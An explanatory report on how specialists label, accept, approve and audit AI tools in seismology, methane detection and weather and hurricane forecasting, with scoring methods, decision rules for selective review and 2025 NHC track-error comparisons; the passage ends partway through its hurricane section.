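# Human oversight of AI tools in scientific measurement and hazard prediction

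## What AI tools measure and predict, and where specialists check them

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools do a growing share of Earth observation and hazard forecasting. Weather services use AI models to forecast wind, rain and hurricane paths several days ahead. Seismic networks use AI to find earthquakes in their instruments' recordings, and a United Nations observatory uses it to spot methane leaks in satellite images. Trained people did this work before, and agencies have kept many of them to supervise the tools. Specialist supervision means that a trained scientist or forecaster labels, tests, edits, approves or audits what an AI tool produces. It requires money and staff time, and a specialist can make a good output worse as well as correct a bad one, so agencies have to decide where supervision is worthwhile.

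### Measurement and prediction

Some of these tools measure what is there now or has just happened, such as a small earthquake, a gas plume over a pipeline or thick ice in a shipping lane. Others predict what will happen, such as rain over Hamburg on Thursday.

Whether a tool measures or predicts affects how people can check its output. A second analyst can look at the same satellite image immediately and disagree about the plume, but they may never learn for certain who was right, because nobody measured the gas at the pipeline. Before Thursday, a forecaster can check the prediction of Thursday's rain only against other forecasts and her own sense of the weather, but by Friday the rain gauge readings mostly show whether it was right.

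Many warnings need both measurement and prediction. A flood forecast starts from measured rain and river levels, and its value depends on the lead time, the time between a warning and the event. Testers score measurement and prediction tools against reference data, a record they treat as true. Experts often make that record, and they do not always agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Sea-Ice Type Mapping with Multiple Ice Charts* (2026) cites a comparison in which analysts drew substantially different ice charts from the same radar image.

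### How the tools turn data into an output

Phase pickers, image classifiers and AI weather models mostly use neural networks, programs whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Developers train a network on examples paired with the right answers, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the output is close to those answers. The three kinds of tool differ considerably in their inputs, their outputs and the source of the right answers.

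A phase picker is a program that marks when an earthquake's waves arrive in a seismometer recording. P waves travel fastest and arrive first. S waves follow, often partly hidden by the tail of the P waves, which makes them harder to mark. *PhaseNet* (Zhu and Beroza, 2018) described a picker that has since gone into routine use. It takes in ground motion in three directions, sampled 100 times a second, and for every sample it gives three probabilities that add up to one: that a P wave is arriving, that an S wave is arriving, or that there is only noise. Wherever the P or S probability peaks above 0.5, the program records a pick at the time of the peak.

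Zhu and Beroza used 779,514 recordings on which analysts in Northern California had marked both arrivals, and they treated these marks as the correct answers. Because the analysts' times contain errors, Zhu and Beroza trained the program on a narrow bell curve around each marked time, with a standard deviation of a tenth of a second, rather than on a single instant.

After picking, a program called an associator groups picks from many stations that could come from the same earthquake. Other software then works out the earthquake's location and magnitude before it enters a catalogue. Most pickers process each station separately, which *Event-Centric Earthquake Monitoring with a Multi-Station Transformer* (2026) identifies as a weakness. They miss faint arrivals that would stand out next to neighbouring stations' recordings, and they can mistake a burst of local noise for an arrival even when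 no other station recorded it.

An image classifier assigns each pixel in an image to a class. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025) built one for the UN Environment Programme's methane alert system, described in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*. Its data come mainly from EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station that splits reflected sunlight into many narrow bands of wavelength. Methane absorbs some of those wavelengths more than others. A standard calculation, the matched filter, compares each pixel with methane's known pattern and combines the bands into a single map of excess methane. The map contains many false signals because roads, solar panels and desert dunes can produce a similar pattern. The classifier uses the map and an ordinary colour image to estimate the probability that each pixel lies in a plume. In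 daily use, the system averages the outputs of five copies of the classifier, each trained from a different random start, and sends the patches it flags to analysts. Computing time is hardly a constraint, since the five copies take about eight seconds to run on a laptop and the scene takes about two minutes to download.

A conventional, physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI model that Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), now runs beside its physics-based one. AICON covers the globe with about 2.9 million grid cells, roughly 13 km apart, and represents wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at 13 heights above each. It uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state three hours ago to predict the state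 three hours from now. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the new starting point. A forecast for seven and a half days needs sixty such steps, and an error in an early step carries into the later ones.

Training such a model requires years of complete weather maps, but nobody has ever measured the whole atmosphere at once. Developers therefore use a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, which fills the gaps left by stations, balloons and satellites. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis with a grid of about 31 km, but DWD trained AICON on its own finer reanalysis. AICON therefore depends on conventional forecasting both for its training data and for its daily starting state, which comes from DWD's physics-based system.

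### The four points of supervision

Specialists can oversee an AI tool at four points: when they label the training data, when they accept the tool for use, when they edit or approve a single output, and when they audit outputs afterwards. To illustrate, suppose a river agency wants a tool that uses the rain forecast and upstream gauge readings every morning to estimate the probability that the river will overflow its banks in a certain town within a day.

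Specialists first label the data. Hydrologists go through decades of gauge records and mark the days when the river really flooded. They remove a rise caused by a tree trunk jammed against the gauge, and add a flood that went unrecorded because the gauge had washed away. The tool will tend to reproduce any mistakes they leave in. The methane team took unusual care with its labels. At least two analysts independently verified every plume in its archive, and a third checked any plume that led to a notification. Reviewers also checked the scenes labelled as free of plumes. The analysts could look at earlier and later images of the same spot, which helps to tell a leak from an oddly coloured rock, whereas the classifier is given only one scene.

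Labels that specialists made for another purpose can be poorly suited to training an AI tool. Ice analysts draw polygons on a chart around areas of similar ice and record the share of each ice type inside. These charts work well enough for ships' captains, but *Multi-Label Proportion Learning for Sea-Ice Type Prediction* (2026) explains that standard training methods need a label for each pixel, which the charts don't contain.

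Acceptance is the decision to rely on the tool. The river agency first validates the tool by testing it on data it has not learned from, in this case floods from years left out of the training. It then runs the tool through a winter without telling the public, while duty forecasters compare its output each morning with their existing method. DWD took AICON through much the same stages. The model began running around the clock on 2 September 2025. Staff compared its forecasts with observations and with the physics-based model, and forecasters judged it in their daily work for months before it became fully operational on 2 March 2026.

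Specialists may also have to recheck an AI tool they have already accepted if its inputs change. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) upgraded its physics-based system, which changed the starting states that its AI model receives. The AI model's errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%, even though the model itself had not changed, and ECMWF had to retrain it on the new data. The river agency would face the same problem if someone replaced an upstream gauge.

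One evening in November, the tool gives a 70% chance of a flood. The duty forecaster looks at the radar, calls the operator of the reservoir upstream and learns that the gates will stay shut overnight. She can issue the warning, soften it or hold it back. This is approval, the most visible kind of supervision and the one done under time pressure. At the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), forecasters have three hours between the nominal start of a forecast cycle and the release of the official forecast, the one a public agency issues after its specialists have weighed all the models. Specialists also have to approve each output separately, so their work grows with the number of outputs, while a corrected label benefits everything the tool later produces.

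In spring the agency's hydrologists verify the winter's forecasts by comparing them with what the river did. The NHC verifies its forecasts after each season against a "best track", a smoothed history of each storm that specialists compile once it is over. The hydrologists also carry out an error audit, in which experts inspect outputs or training labels to find and count mistakes. They might trace a run of false alarms to one faulty gauge and then recheck the labels. An audit can also reveal the specialists' own mistakes. Zhu and Beroza reviewed cases where PhaseNet and the analysts disagreed and found some in which the analyst's mark looked wrong and the program's more reasonable.

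### How to score a tool

Suppose the river agency scores its tool over 1,000 days, including 20 with floods. A hit is a flood the tool flagged, a miss is a flood it did not flag, and a false alarm is a flag with no flood. The agency must choose the probability threshold for a flag, and the table compares two thresholds with a tool that never warns. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Quiet days, no flag | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio | Critical success index | Accuracy |
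|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 50% or more | 15 | 5 | 15 | 965 | 75% | 50% | 0.43 | 98.0% |
| Flag at 30% or more | 18 | 2 | 42 | 938 | 90% | 70% | 0.29 | 95.6% |
| Never flag | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 0% | undefined | 0 | 98.0% |

Plain accuracy, the share of days on which the tool was right, is worthless here. A tool that never warns anyone scores 98.0%, exactly as well as one that catches three floods in four, and better than one that catches nine in ten. Quiet days are so common that they swamp everything else. The scores in general use therefore leave the quiet days out:

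- Probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses). With the 50% rule this is 15/20, or 75%. Machine-learning researchers call the same number recall.
- False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms), here 15/30, or 50%. Machine-learning researchers prefer its complement, precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), which is also 50% in this case.
- Critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms), here 15/35, or 0.43. It runs from 0 to 1.

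Many papers also combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The 50% rule has an F1 score of 0.60.

No formula determines which rule the town should prefer. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% catches three more floods but adds 27 false alarms. The critical success index falls because it weighs misses and false alarms equally, though people who live by the river may well weigh them differently.

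The methane team's best-scoring combination raised many false alarms where plumes were rare. On small test tiles, about half of which contained a plume, 80% of the pixels it flagged lay in a plume. The team then tried it on 200 full satellite scenes, in which nearly all the ground is free of methane plumes. It found 207 of 311 plumes and raised 1,501 false alarms, so only about one flagged patch in eight was real. The two results are not strictly comparable, since one counts pixels and the other whole patches, but the second is closer to what an analyst working through full scenes would see. A simple cut-off applied to the same methane map did much worse, raising more than 79,000 false alarms.

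The scores also depend on what the tester counts as correct. Zhu and Beroza counted a pick as correct only if it fell within a tenth of a second of the analyst's. By that rule, PhaseNet reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.86 for P waves, and 0.85 and 0.76 for S waves. They note that a looser limit would have raised the scores. For methane, a flagged patch counted as correct if it overlapped the analysts' outline at all.

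Forecasts of a quantity need other measures. The simplest is the mean error, the average size of the gap between forecast and outcome: so many centimetres of river level, or so many nautical miles between the forecast and actual position of a storm. A mean error says little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were, and skill supplies one by comparing the forecast with a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

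If the tool's forecasts of the river's level are off by 30 cm on average, and a baseline that assumes tomorrow's level will equal today's is off by 50 cm, the skill is 100 × (50 − 30) / 50 = 40%. A forecast worse than the baseline has negative skill. The NHC's baseline for storm paths is a small statistical model that uses the storm's recent movement and the behavior of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors can rise while skill stays high. In the Atlantic in 2025, the NHC's errors in storm strength were well above their five-year average. But the storms were harder to forecast, so the baseline's errors had also grown, by as much as 90%, and skill stayed near its record high.

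Mean error can favour blurred forecasts over more useful ones. This matters particularly for AI models because developers usually train them to reduce some version of it. *CCTF publish new explainer*, from the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), describes the "double penalty". A model that forecasts a small, violent rainstorm in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once for predicting rain where none fell and once for missing the rain that did. A forecast of drizzle over the whole area scores better, though it is less useful to anyone in the storm's path. DWD saw this effect in an early, coarser version of AICON. Training over a full day's forecast gave lower errors than the physics-based model for many quantities, but it weakened weather features smaller than about 1,000 km, and DWD dropped the method.

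Probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that the river floods on about 30% of the mornings when the tool gives a 30% chance. NHC forecasters themselves estimate, in steps of 10%, the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi and colleagues checked the 664 such forecasts made for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were well calibrated, except that those at the upper end were slightly too low. In the seven-day outlooks, disturbances given a 10–30% chance became cyclones more often than forecast. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because a flood tool that gave 2% every morning would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 days in the table but would never help anyone decide when to leave.

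### How far AI is in operational use

Weather forecasting has gone furthest in putting AI tools into operation. DWD now bases its weather warnings partly on AICON's output. ECMWF put its AI model, the AIFS, into operation in 2025. A second version went live on 12 May 2026, the same day as an upgrade to the physics-based system that still runs alongside it (ECMWF, 2026). In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has put three AI-driven global systems into operation, including a hybrid that combines AI with physics-based forecasts. NOAA's NHC first used AI models in real-time operations in the 2025 season, though output from some of them did not reliably arrive in time for forecasters to use. Britain's Met Office has been more cautious and still runs a physics-based model operationally while it develops an AI model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute.

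The use of AI in measurement is more uneven. The methane system is in daily use. In its first eleven months it processed 25,024 scenes, from which analysts verified 2,851 leaks and the UN observatory sent 834 notifications. Ice analysts still draw their charts by hand. Southern California's seismic network has kept a manually reviewed catalogue since 1932. Tepp, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Improvements from incorporating machine learning algorithms into near real-time operational post-processing* that PhaseNet now refines small earthquakes before an analyst reviews them, and that it yields two to three times as many picks as the older method. The same network is building a system that would run AI pickers on the continuous data stream, but Zhou, Tam and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward an AI-Enhanced Near-Real-Time Earthquake Cataloging System* that the use of such tools in routine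 regional monitoring "has remained limited".

It is less clear how long specialists will keep approving individual outputs. In *Forecasting the Future*, an article for the World Meteorological Organization, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) expect that some routine forecasts may at some point become fully automatic, but that experts will "probably" keep scrutinizing forecasts and warnings on which lives and property depend.

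## Three views of how much specialists should decide

Forecasters have argued about their role in forecasting since computer models of the atmosphere arrived in the 1960s. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) called the matter "very sensitive and highly debated". Three positions recur, and they apply to AI tools as much as to the older models.

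People who favour full approval want a specialist to sign off every output on which something important depends. People who favour audit only want specialists to build the tool, test it and inspect its record, but want its outputs released unchanged. People who favour selective review want specialists to check only some outputs. At the river agency, the duty forecaster would check the flood tool every morning under full approval, never under audit only, and on perhaps ten mornings a winter under selective review. Few agencies take the same approach to everything they issue.

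### Full approval

Among forecasting agencies, the NHC comes closest to full approval. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett gives a "resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI will replace hurricane forecasters. He argues that no model will ever be perfect, and that the many new models make "trusted experts in the loop" more necessary because someone has to make sense of them. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, takes a similar view. According to its *AI in weather science*, meteorologists will keep a vital role in "validating and issuing forecasts and guidance". It also has no current plans to let AI generate the operational Shipping Forecast, its bulletin for vessels around the British Isles.

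They argue partly that forecasters have information the model lacks. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, who heads operations at the NHC, says an algorithm can give a track probability but does not use "live aircraft and satellite data" to work out how the storm is structured at that moment. Satellite readings do reach an AI weather model through the map of the atmosphere from which it starts, so his claim is narrower than it sounds. But a specialist can also study the latest picture of the storm's centre, or a reading that an aircraft has just sent back. Similarly, the river forecaster who rang the reservoir operator learned something that no gauge had recorded.

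Forecasters may also recognise a situation without precedent. Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's Chief AI Officer, told Tech Monitor that AI models "may struggle with unprecedented events", such as volcanic eruptions or extremes missing from their training data. She expects the problem to matter more as the climate departs from the historical record. A neural network returns an output for any input, even an unprecedented one. A forecaster who notices that the sea is warmer than ever before can reason from physics about what the heat will do to a storm. But the forecaster has never seen such a sea either, and the model was trained on decades of global weather, far more than anyone sees in a career. The forecaster's advantage depends on whether physical understanding carries over to new conditions better than learned patterns do, which needs to be tested.

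Specialists can also keep the forecast steady. Brown says a single model can "wildly flip" its forecast of a storm's path or strength from one run to the next. Suppose a model predicts landfall at one city in the morning, at another 300 km along the coast in the afternoon, and at the first again by night. If the first city's mayor followed every run, he or she would order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. A specialist can move the official forecast part of the way and wait for the next run. Hogsett calls the official forecast the "most skillful and consistent", better than any individual model. He does not compare it in that statement with consensus aids, which are forecasts a computer makes by averaging several models. Averaging also smooths out the jumps of a single model, so steadiness alone may not require a person.

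A specialist can also answer for a decision. Stuart and colleagues (2006) list readiness to "accept accountability when mistakes are made" among the traits of a good forecaster. After a flood, the duty forecaster can tell an inquiry why she held back a warning, which a program can't do. Agencies also worry about public trust. Dale says that sharing a model the Met Office did not itself trust would undermine confidence it has spent 150 years building. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports a survey in which 11% of people were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts, against 30% for established methods. Both kinds of forecast come from computers, so the survey doesn't measure how much confidence a specialist's approval adds.

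All of this would justify checking some outputs. To justify checking all of them, supporters of full approval must also assume that nobody can tell beforehand which ones will be bad. A badly wrong forecast may look as plausible as a good one. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* that detailed models now draw storms so realistically that a forecaster can be lulled into taking the picture for fact. If dangerous errors look like ordinary outputs, any rule for choosing which outputs to check will miss some of them. A check takes minutes, and skipping it could lead to a missed warning that kills people. That is the best argument for full approval, but the forecaster who approves every output sees the same realistic pictures and can be misled by them too.

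### Audit only

The argument for leaving a tool's output unchanged began in psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl gathered about twenty studies that compared trained professionals' judgement with a simple statistical formula, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies of health and human behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33–47% of the studies and the professionals in 6–16%. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas.

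Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, argued in 1979 that people are good at knowing which facts matter and bad at combining them. Even formulas that gave every factor equal weight tended to beat expert judgement. On his account, experts should choose what goes into the formula and then not interfere with the calculation.

Meehl himself recognized that people should sometimes overrule a formula. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. In the journal *Science* in 1989, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that professionals who are free to overrule a formula do so too often, and that they are wrong more often than right when they do.

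Weather forecasters have struggled to beat simple statistics at routine forecasts, even though they make thousands of similar predictions and learn the results within days, which should give them an advantage over parole boards. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* (Baars, Mass and Albright) compared human and statistical forecasts for 30 US cities from July to early November 2003. The statistical forecasts came from equations that convert a physics-based model's output into a local forecast, averaged across four models. The forecasters' temperatures were off by 2.35°F on average, and the statistical average was off by 2.29°F. The forecasters were slightly more accurate on the first day's high (2.04°F against 2.10°F) and less accurate on the overnight lows. *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Mass and Baars, 2005) extended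 the comparison to a full year at 29 locations and found the statistical average "competitive or superior to human forecasts at nearly all locations".

A difference of 0.06°F is too small for the public to notice. But the forecasters evidently relied on the same statistics, since their errors rose and fell with those of the average, and their extra work did not improve accuracy overall. MetEd, a training service for forecasters, now teaches that such averages are more accurate over long periods than either individual models or forecasters.

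Editing can also do unnoticed harm. Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) report in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology began to score its edited forecasts against the automated ones and found that forecasters had unknowingly made temperature forecasts worse in the Northern Territory's 2016 dry season. In later seasons they mostly left the automated temperatures alone, and short-range forecasts gained more than a day of skill, so that a three-day forecast became at least as good as a two-day forecast had been.

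The Bureau also found a way to use its forecasters' knowledge without having them adjust each forecast. They had been improving the automated wind forecasts for high mountain peaks by hand. In an approach Dawes would have approved of, Bureau staff interviewed the forecasters, programmed their techniques and ran the program on past weather. Its forecasts beat the old automated ones and, at five to seven days ahead, the forecasters' own.

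Many countries have too few forecasters to approve many forecasts. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, write that hundreds of millions of farmers in low- and middle-income countries lack forecasts of the weather that matters most to them. AI models could supply these cheaply. Jean and colleagues describe rainfall forecasts for East Africa that combine AI with physics and need no supercomputer. If a forecaster had to approve every forecast, farmers who now lack forecasts might still get none.

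Committed advocates of audit-only oversight are hard to find in hazard forecasting. Stuart and colleagues cite a 2015 prediction that forecasting might become completely automatic within 10 to 20 years. Their 2022 article describes a possible future in which people mainly develop algorithms, verify forecasts and deal with users, but their consensus is that forecasters will stay more involved than that. Aitken and colleagues perhaps come closest to the audit-only view. They want forecast providers to test their systems by agreed rules and people to certify that the providers did so. Their checklist does not require a forecaster to approve each day's forecast, though they do not argue against such approval.

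One of their hypothetical cases also shows what poor testing can miss. A minister picks a leading model because its average rainfall errors are small. The model predicts drizzle on so many dry days that it forecasts more than twice as many wet days as occur, and farmers who wait for dry weather are left with few days to harvest. Specialists could catch that fault before release if they tested for it. A fault that appears only in a rare storm is harder to catch in time, because an audit in spring comes too late to help people who got no warning of a storm in November.

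### Selective review

Stuart and colleagues proposed in 2006 that meteorologists might become "forecast managers", much like airline pilots, who let a large aircraft mostly fly itself and take over at take-off, on landing or when a computer fails. In 2022, Neil Stuart and a largely different team of 18 meteorologists and one cognitive-systems engineer expected better models to reduce forecasters' control over the numbers "to only high-impact events". *Trends in the Evolving Role of the Forecaster* (Novak, 2017) described American forecasting as converging on much the same position. According to *From Short Fuse Warnings to Long Range Forecasts*, forecasters at the private company AccuWeather already concentrate on high-impact weather because they can add most to the models there. Even the Met Office, which supports human approval, describes meteorologists as "using their expert knowledge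 where it counts".

Their main premise is that review helps, but only in a minority of cases. Novak calls the record of human edits "decidedly mixed", and says it varies with the quantity being forecast, the number of days ahead and how unusual the weather is.

The best example comes from the same Australian bureau whose forecasters had made temperature forecasts for the Northern Territory worse. Forecasters across the country later learned to leave forecasts of ordinary temperatures alone, but they kept editing forecasts of extreme heat, convinced that they were helping. The usual average error showed no benefit, but extreme days are too rare to affect it much. Scoring only the days that turned out hot would have rewarded a forecaster who predicted heat every day, so the Bureau's scientists developed a score that covers every day but counts only how well a forecast handles temperatures above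 a high threshold, set at each weather station's 97th percentile. By that measure, the forecasters' edits did help in the "Black Summer" of 2019–20. At short range, an edited forecast was about as good as an unedited one issued a day later, and the improvement was statistically significant for forecasts one to three days ahead.

However, "unusual" needs a careful definition. Mass and Baars found that forecasters did best relative to statistical forecasts when temperatures were far from normal for the time of year. But in the earlier study of 30 cities, on days when the temperature had changed by at least 10°F since the day before, the statistical average beat the forecasters by more than usual, with an error of 3.48°F compared with their 3.64°F, so an agency that sent every sharp change to a forecaster would not have improved its forecasts.

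Severe storms are a more promising category for human forecasters. *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, points out that an error of about 1°C in the air temperature some 3 km up can make a model wrong about whether thunderstorms will form. It argues that models will keep making errors of that size, so forecasters should still be able to help with severe weather.

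Selective review also saves time. A Canadian forecast centre automated its longer-range forecasts in 2001, mainly because of workload. Purcell recalls that complaints went up, "especially from meteorologists convinced that they could do a better job". The centre's Winnipeg office began detailed verification the same year and revived its short-range forecasting techniques, and the official forecasts improved considerably. Purcell does not separate the effects of the freed time and the verification, so the case is suggestive at most.

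People overseeing an AI tool need to know when to step in. Three signs are high stakes, unfamiliar conditions and a known fault in the tool. Stuart and colleagues suggested in 2022 that forecasters could spot unfamiliar conditions by watching for observations outside the range on which a machine-learning tool was trained. In south-western Australia, automated forecasts predicted winds that were too weak because some privately run weather stations measured wind at non-standard heights, which distorted the data behind the forecasts. Forecasters who knew this raised the predicted winds and gained one to two days of skill at short range. Loveday and colleagues note that weather models have historically taken about a decade to gain one day of skill.

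Supporters of full approval can fairly object to the comparison with pilots, because a pilot knows when the landing is but a forecaster may get no warning that a forecast is about to fail. Stuart and colleagues say that forecasters must keep up their skill in analysing local weather to catch a tool's unrealistic output. A forecaster who steps in on only ten mornings a winter gets little practice, and only on the hardest days.

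### A rule for choosing what to review

Decision theory offers a simple rule for selective review. An agency should review an output when

(chance it is wrong) × (chance review corrects it) × (loss avoided) > cost of review

The left side is the average gain from one review. Suppose the river agency now runs its flood tool for many places and warns wherever the tool gives at least a 50% chance of a flood. Where the agency doesn't warn, the chance that this decision is wrong equals the chance of a flood. A hydrologist's review costs $60 and has a 25% chance of correcting a wrong decision in time. All the numbers are invented.

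| Output | Chance it is wrong | Chance review corrects it | Loss avoided | Average gain | Review for $60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village, 2% chance of flood, no warning | 2% | 25% | $10,000 | $50 | No |
| Village, 40% chance of flood, no warning | 40% | 25% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Town, 2% chance of flood, no warning | 2% | 25% | $2,000,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

The town's output is well worth a hydrologist's time even though it is 98% likely to be right, because so much is at stake. A review is worth its cost when the chance of error exceeds that cost divided by the other two terms. This threshold is 60 / (0.25 × 10,000), or 2.4%, for the village and 0.012% for the town, so the agency would check the town almost every morning.

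Full approval and audit only are extreme cases of this rule. Reviewers check everything if losses are huge and reviews take few resources, and nothing if they hardly ever correct an error or have no time to. Two people could therefore accept the same rule and still disagree completely about supervision because they put different numbers into it.

The rule as stated leaves out the harm a reviewer can do, which the Northern Territory's forecasters showed can be considerable. Suppose the hydrologist also has a 1% chance of turning a correct decision into a wrong one, and each such mistake also costs $10,000. For the village at 2%, review still gains $50 on average by correcting errors, but it now loses 0.98 × 0.01 × $10,000, or $98, by creating them. The agency would be worse off even if the hydrologist worked for free. When a tool is nearly always right, a reviewer has far more chances to spoil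 a correct output than to fix a wrong one. In this example, she does more harm than good if she spoils more than about one correct decision in 200.

A more serious problem is that the estimate of the chance of error usually comes from the tool itself. Suppose the tool gives the village a 2% chance of flooding on 1,000 mornings when the true chance is 10%. The agency reviews none of them, since 2% is below the 2.4% threshold. It expects 20 floods without a warning, but 100 occur. Reviewing all 1,000 mornings would have cost $60,000, corrected 25 of the errors and avoided $250,000 of losses. The rule fails here because the agency relied on the tool's confidence to decide what to review, and that confidence was wrong on the mornings it skipped.

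Loveday and colleagues found such an error in the Bureau's automated forecasts, which gave too low a chance of rain. Forecasters used past results to calculate a correction for each area, and applying it gained half a day to a day of skill. An agency that had used the uncorrected forecasts to decide which "dry" days to check would have left too many wet days unchecked.

Supporters of full approval worry about unprecedented events, and correcting the tool's probabilities on average does not always address that worry. Suppose the tool gives a 2% chance of flooding on each of another 1,000 mornings, and 20 floods follow, as predicted. Ten of the floods happen on the 990 ordinary mornings. The other 10 happen on 10 mornings with a kind of storm new to the tool, when the river floods every time. A calibration check over all 1,000 mornings would not detect the problem. The agency again reviews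 none of the forecasts, although each review on those 10 mornings would have been worth $2,500 on average if the hydrologist still had a 25% chance of correcting the error.

The agency can partly protect itself by reviewing a random sample of mornings, regardless of the tool's confidence. This would expose a general fault such as the 10% mistaken for 2%, but would probably miss most of the 10 strange mornings. The agency needs a separate alarm for those, such as a test of whether today's rain and river levels lie outside the training data. It also needs to keep the tool's original output beside the edited version, as the Australian bureau does, because otherwise nobody can tell how often review corrects an error and how often it creates one.

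### The questions that divide the three views

The disagreement comes down largely to questions of fact:

- Do specialists make the output better, once their mistakes are set against their corrections? The answer may differ between an ordinary day and a dangerous one. It may also depend on whether the rival is a single model or an average of several, which matters a good deal in scoring hurricane forecasts.
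- Do specialists know something that the tool does not, and do they act on it or defer to the machine? A phone call to a reservoir is hard to automate. A technique for mountain winds turned out to be easy, and each such success strengthens the case for audit only.
- What can anyone test the tool against? Audit only requires a record good enough to reveal a tool's faults before people rely on it. Where experts made the record and disagree among themselves, or where nobody ever learns the true answer, passing the test means less.
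- How do specialists find the errors that remain, and does the tool's stated confidence point towards them? Selective review depends on the answer.
- Is there time to check? A hurricane forecaster has three hours. An earthquake warning may have to go out within seconds, and a specialist who needs a minute to approve it can't help, however good her judgement.

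## Whether forecasters improve on AI hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting offers unusually good evidence on whether specialists improve forecasts. Every year the National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes the errors of its official forecasts alongside those of the models its forecasters consulted, scored on the same storms at the same hours. In 2025, its forecasters consulted a Google DeepMind model for the first time. For two seasons in a row, the DeepMind model has predicted storm paths more accurately than the NHC's forecasters, even though they could consult its forecasts.

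### How the NHC makes a forecast

The NHC issues an official forecast every six hours for each active storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and the storm's intensity (its highest sustained wind speed) at eight lead times from 12 hours to five days. A cycle that nominally begins at 12:00 UTC ends when the NHC releases its forecast at 15:00.

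The forecaster first uses judgement to estimate the storm's current position and strength. On 25 August 2026, a satellite instrument measured peak winds of about 45 knots (83 km/h) in Tropical Storm Iselle, in the eastern Pacific. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 10* (2026), the forecaster estimated the storm's strength at 50 knots because that instrument tends to read low.

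Most of the large physics-based models finish too late to be used in the current official forecast. The American global model, the GFS, finishes the run that starts from 12:00 data at about 16:00, an hour after the official forecast comes out. The NHC calls this a late model. Its forecasters instead use the 06:00 run, which a program shifts so that its prediction for 12:00 matches the storm's observed position and intensity. If the older run put the storm 20 miles too far south at 12:00, the program moves the whole predicted track north. The shifted forecast counts as an early model because it is ready in time.

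The National Hurricane Center (NHC) shifts Google's model in the same way. The model makes 50 slightly different forecasts in each cycle, and the NHC uses their mean. The NHC's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists the model's training data, which include the ERA5 reanalysis and a world archive of past storms' tracks. Specialists compiled those tracks, so their work went into the model before any forecaster edited its output.

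The forecaster also has several consensus aids. The simplest for storm tracks, TVCN, takes a plain average of whichever of its member models are available. A more elaborate one, HCCA, gives more weight to models that have done well and corrects their habitual errors. If a model usually puts storms too far east, HCCA moves its forecast west before averaging.

The forecaster decides which models best capture the storm and blends them, while trying not to change the previous official forecast too abruptly. For Iselle, the National Hurricane Center put one new forecast track "between the NOAA corrected-consensus model HCCA and the Google DeepMind ensemble mean".

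### The 2025 season

In 2025, the NHC issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific. The table gives the average track errors reported by Cangialosi and colleagues, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). It covers only the forecasts for which every model in the comparison was available. Google's model was unavailable early in the season, so the table excludes the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern Pacific storms.

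| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | Atlantic: number of forecasts | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: DeepMind | E. Pacific: HCCA | E. Pacific: number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 193 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 180 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 157 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 116 |
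| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 87 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 | 66 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 49 |

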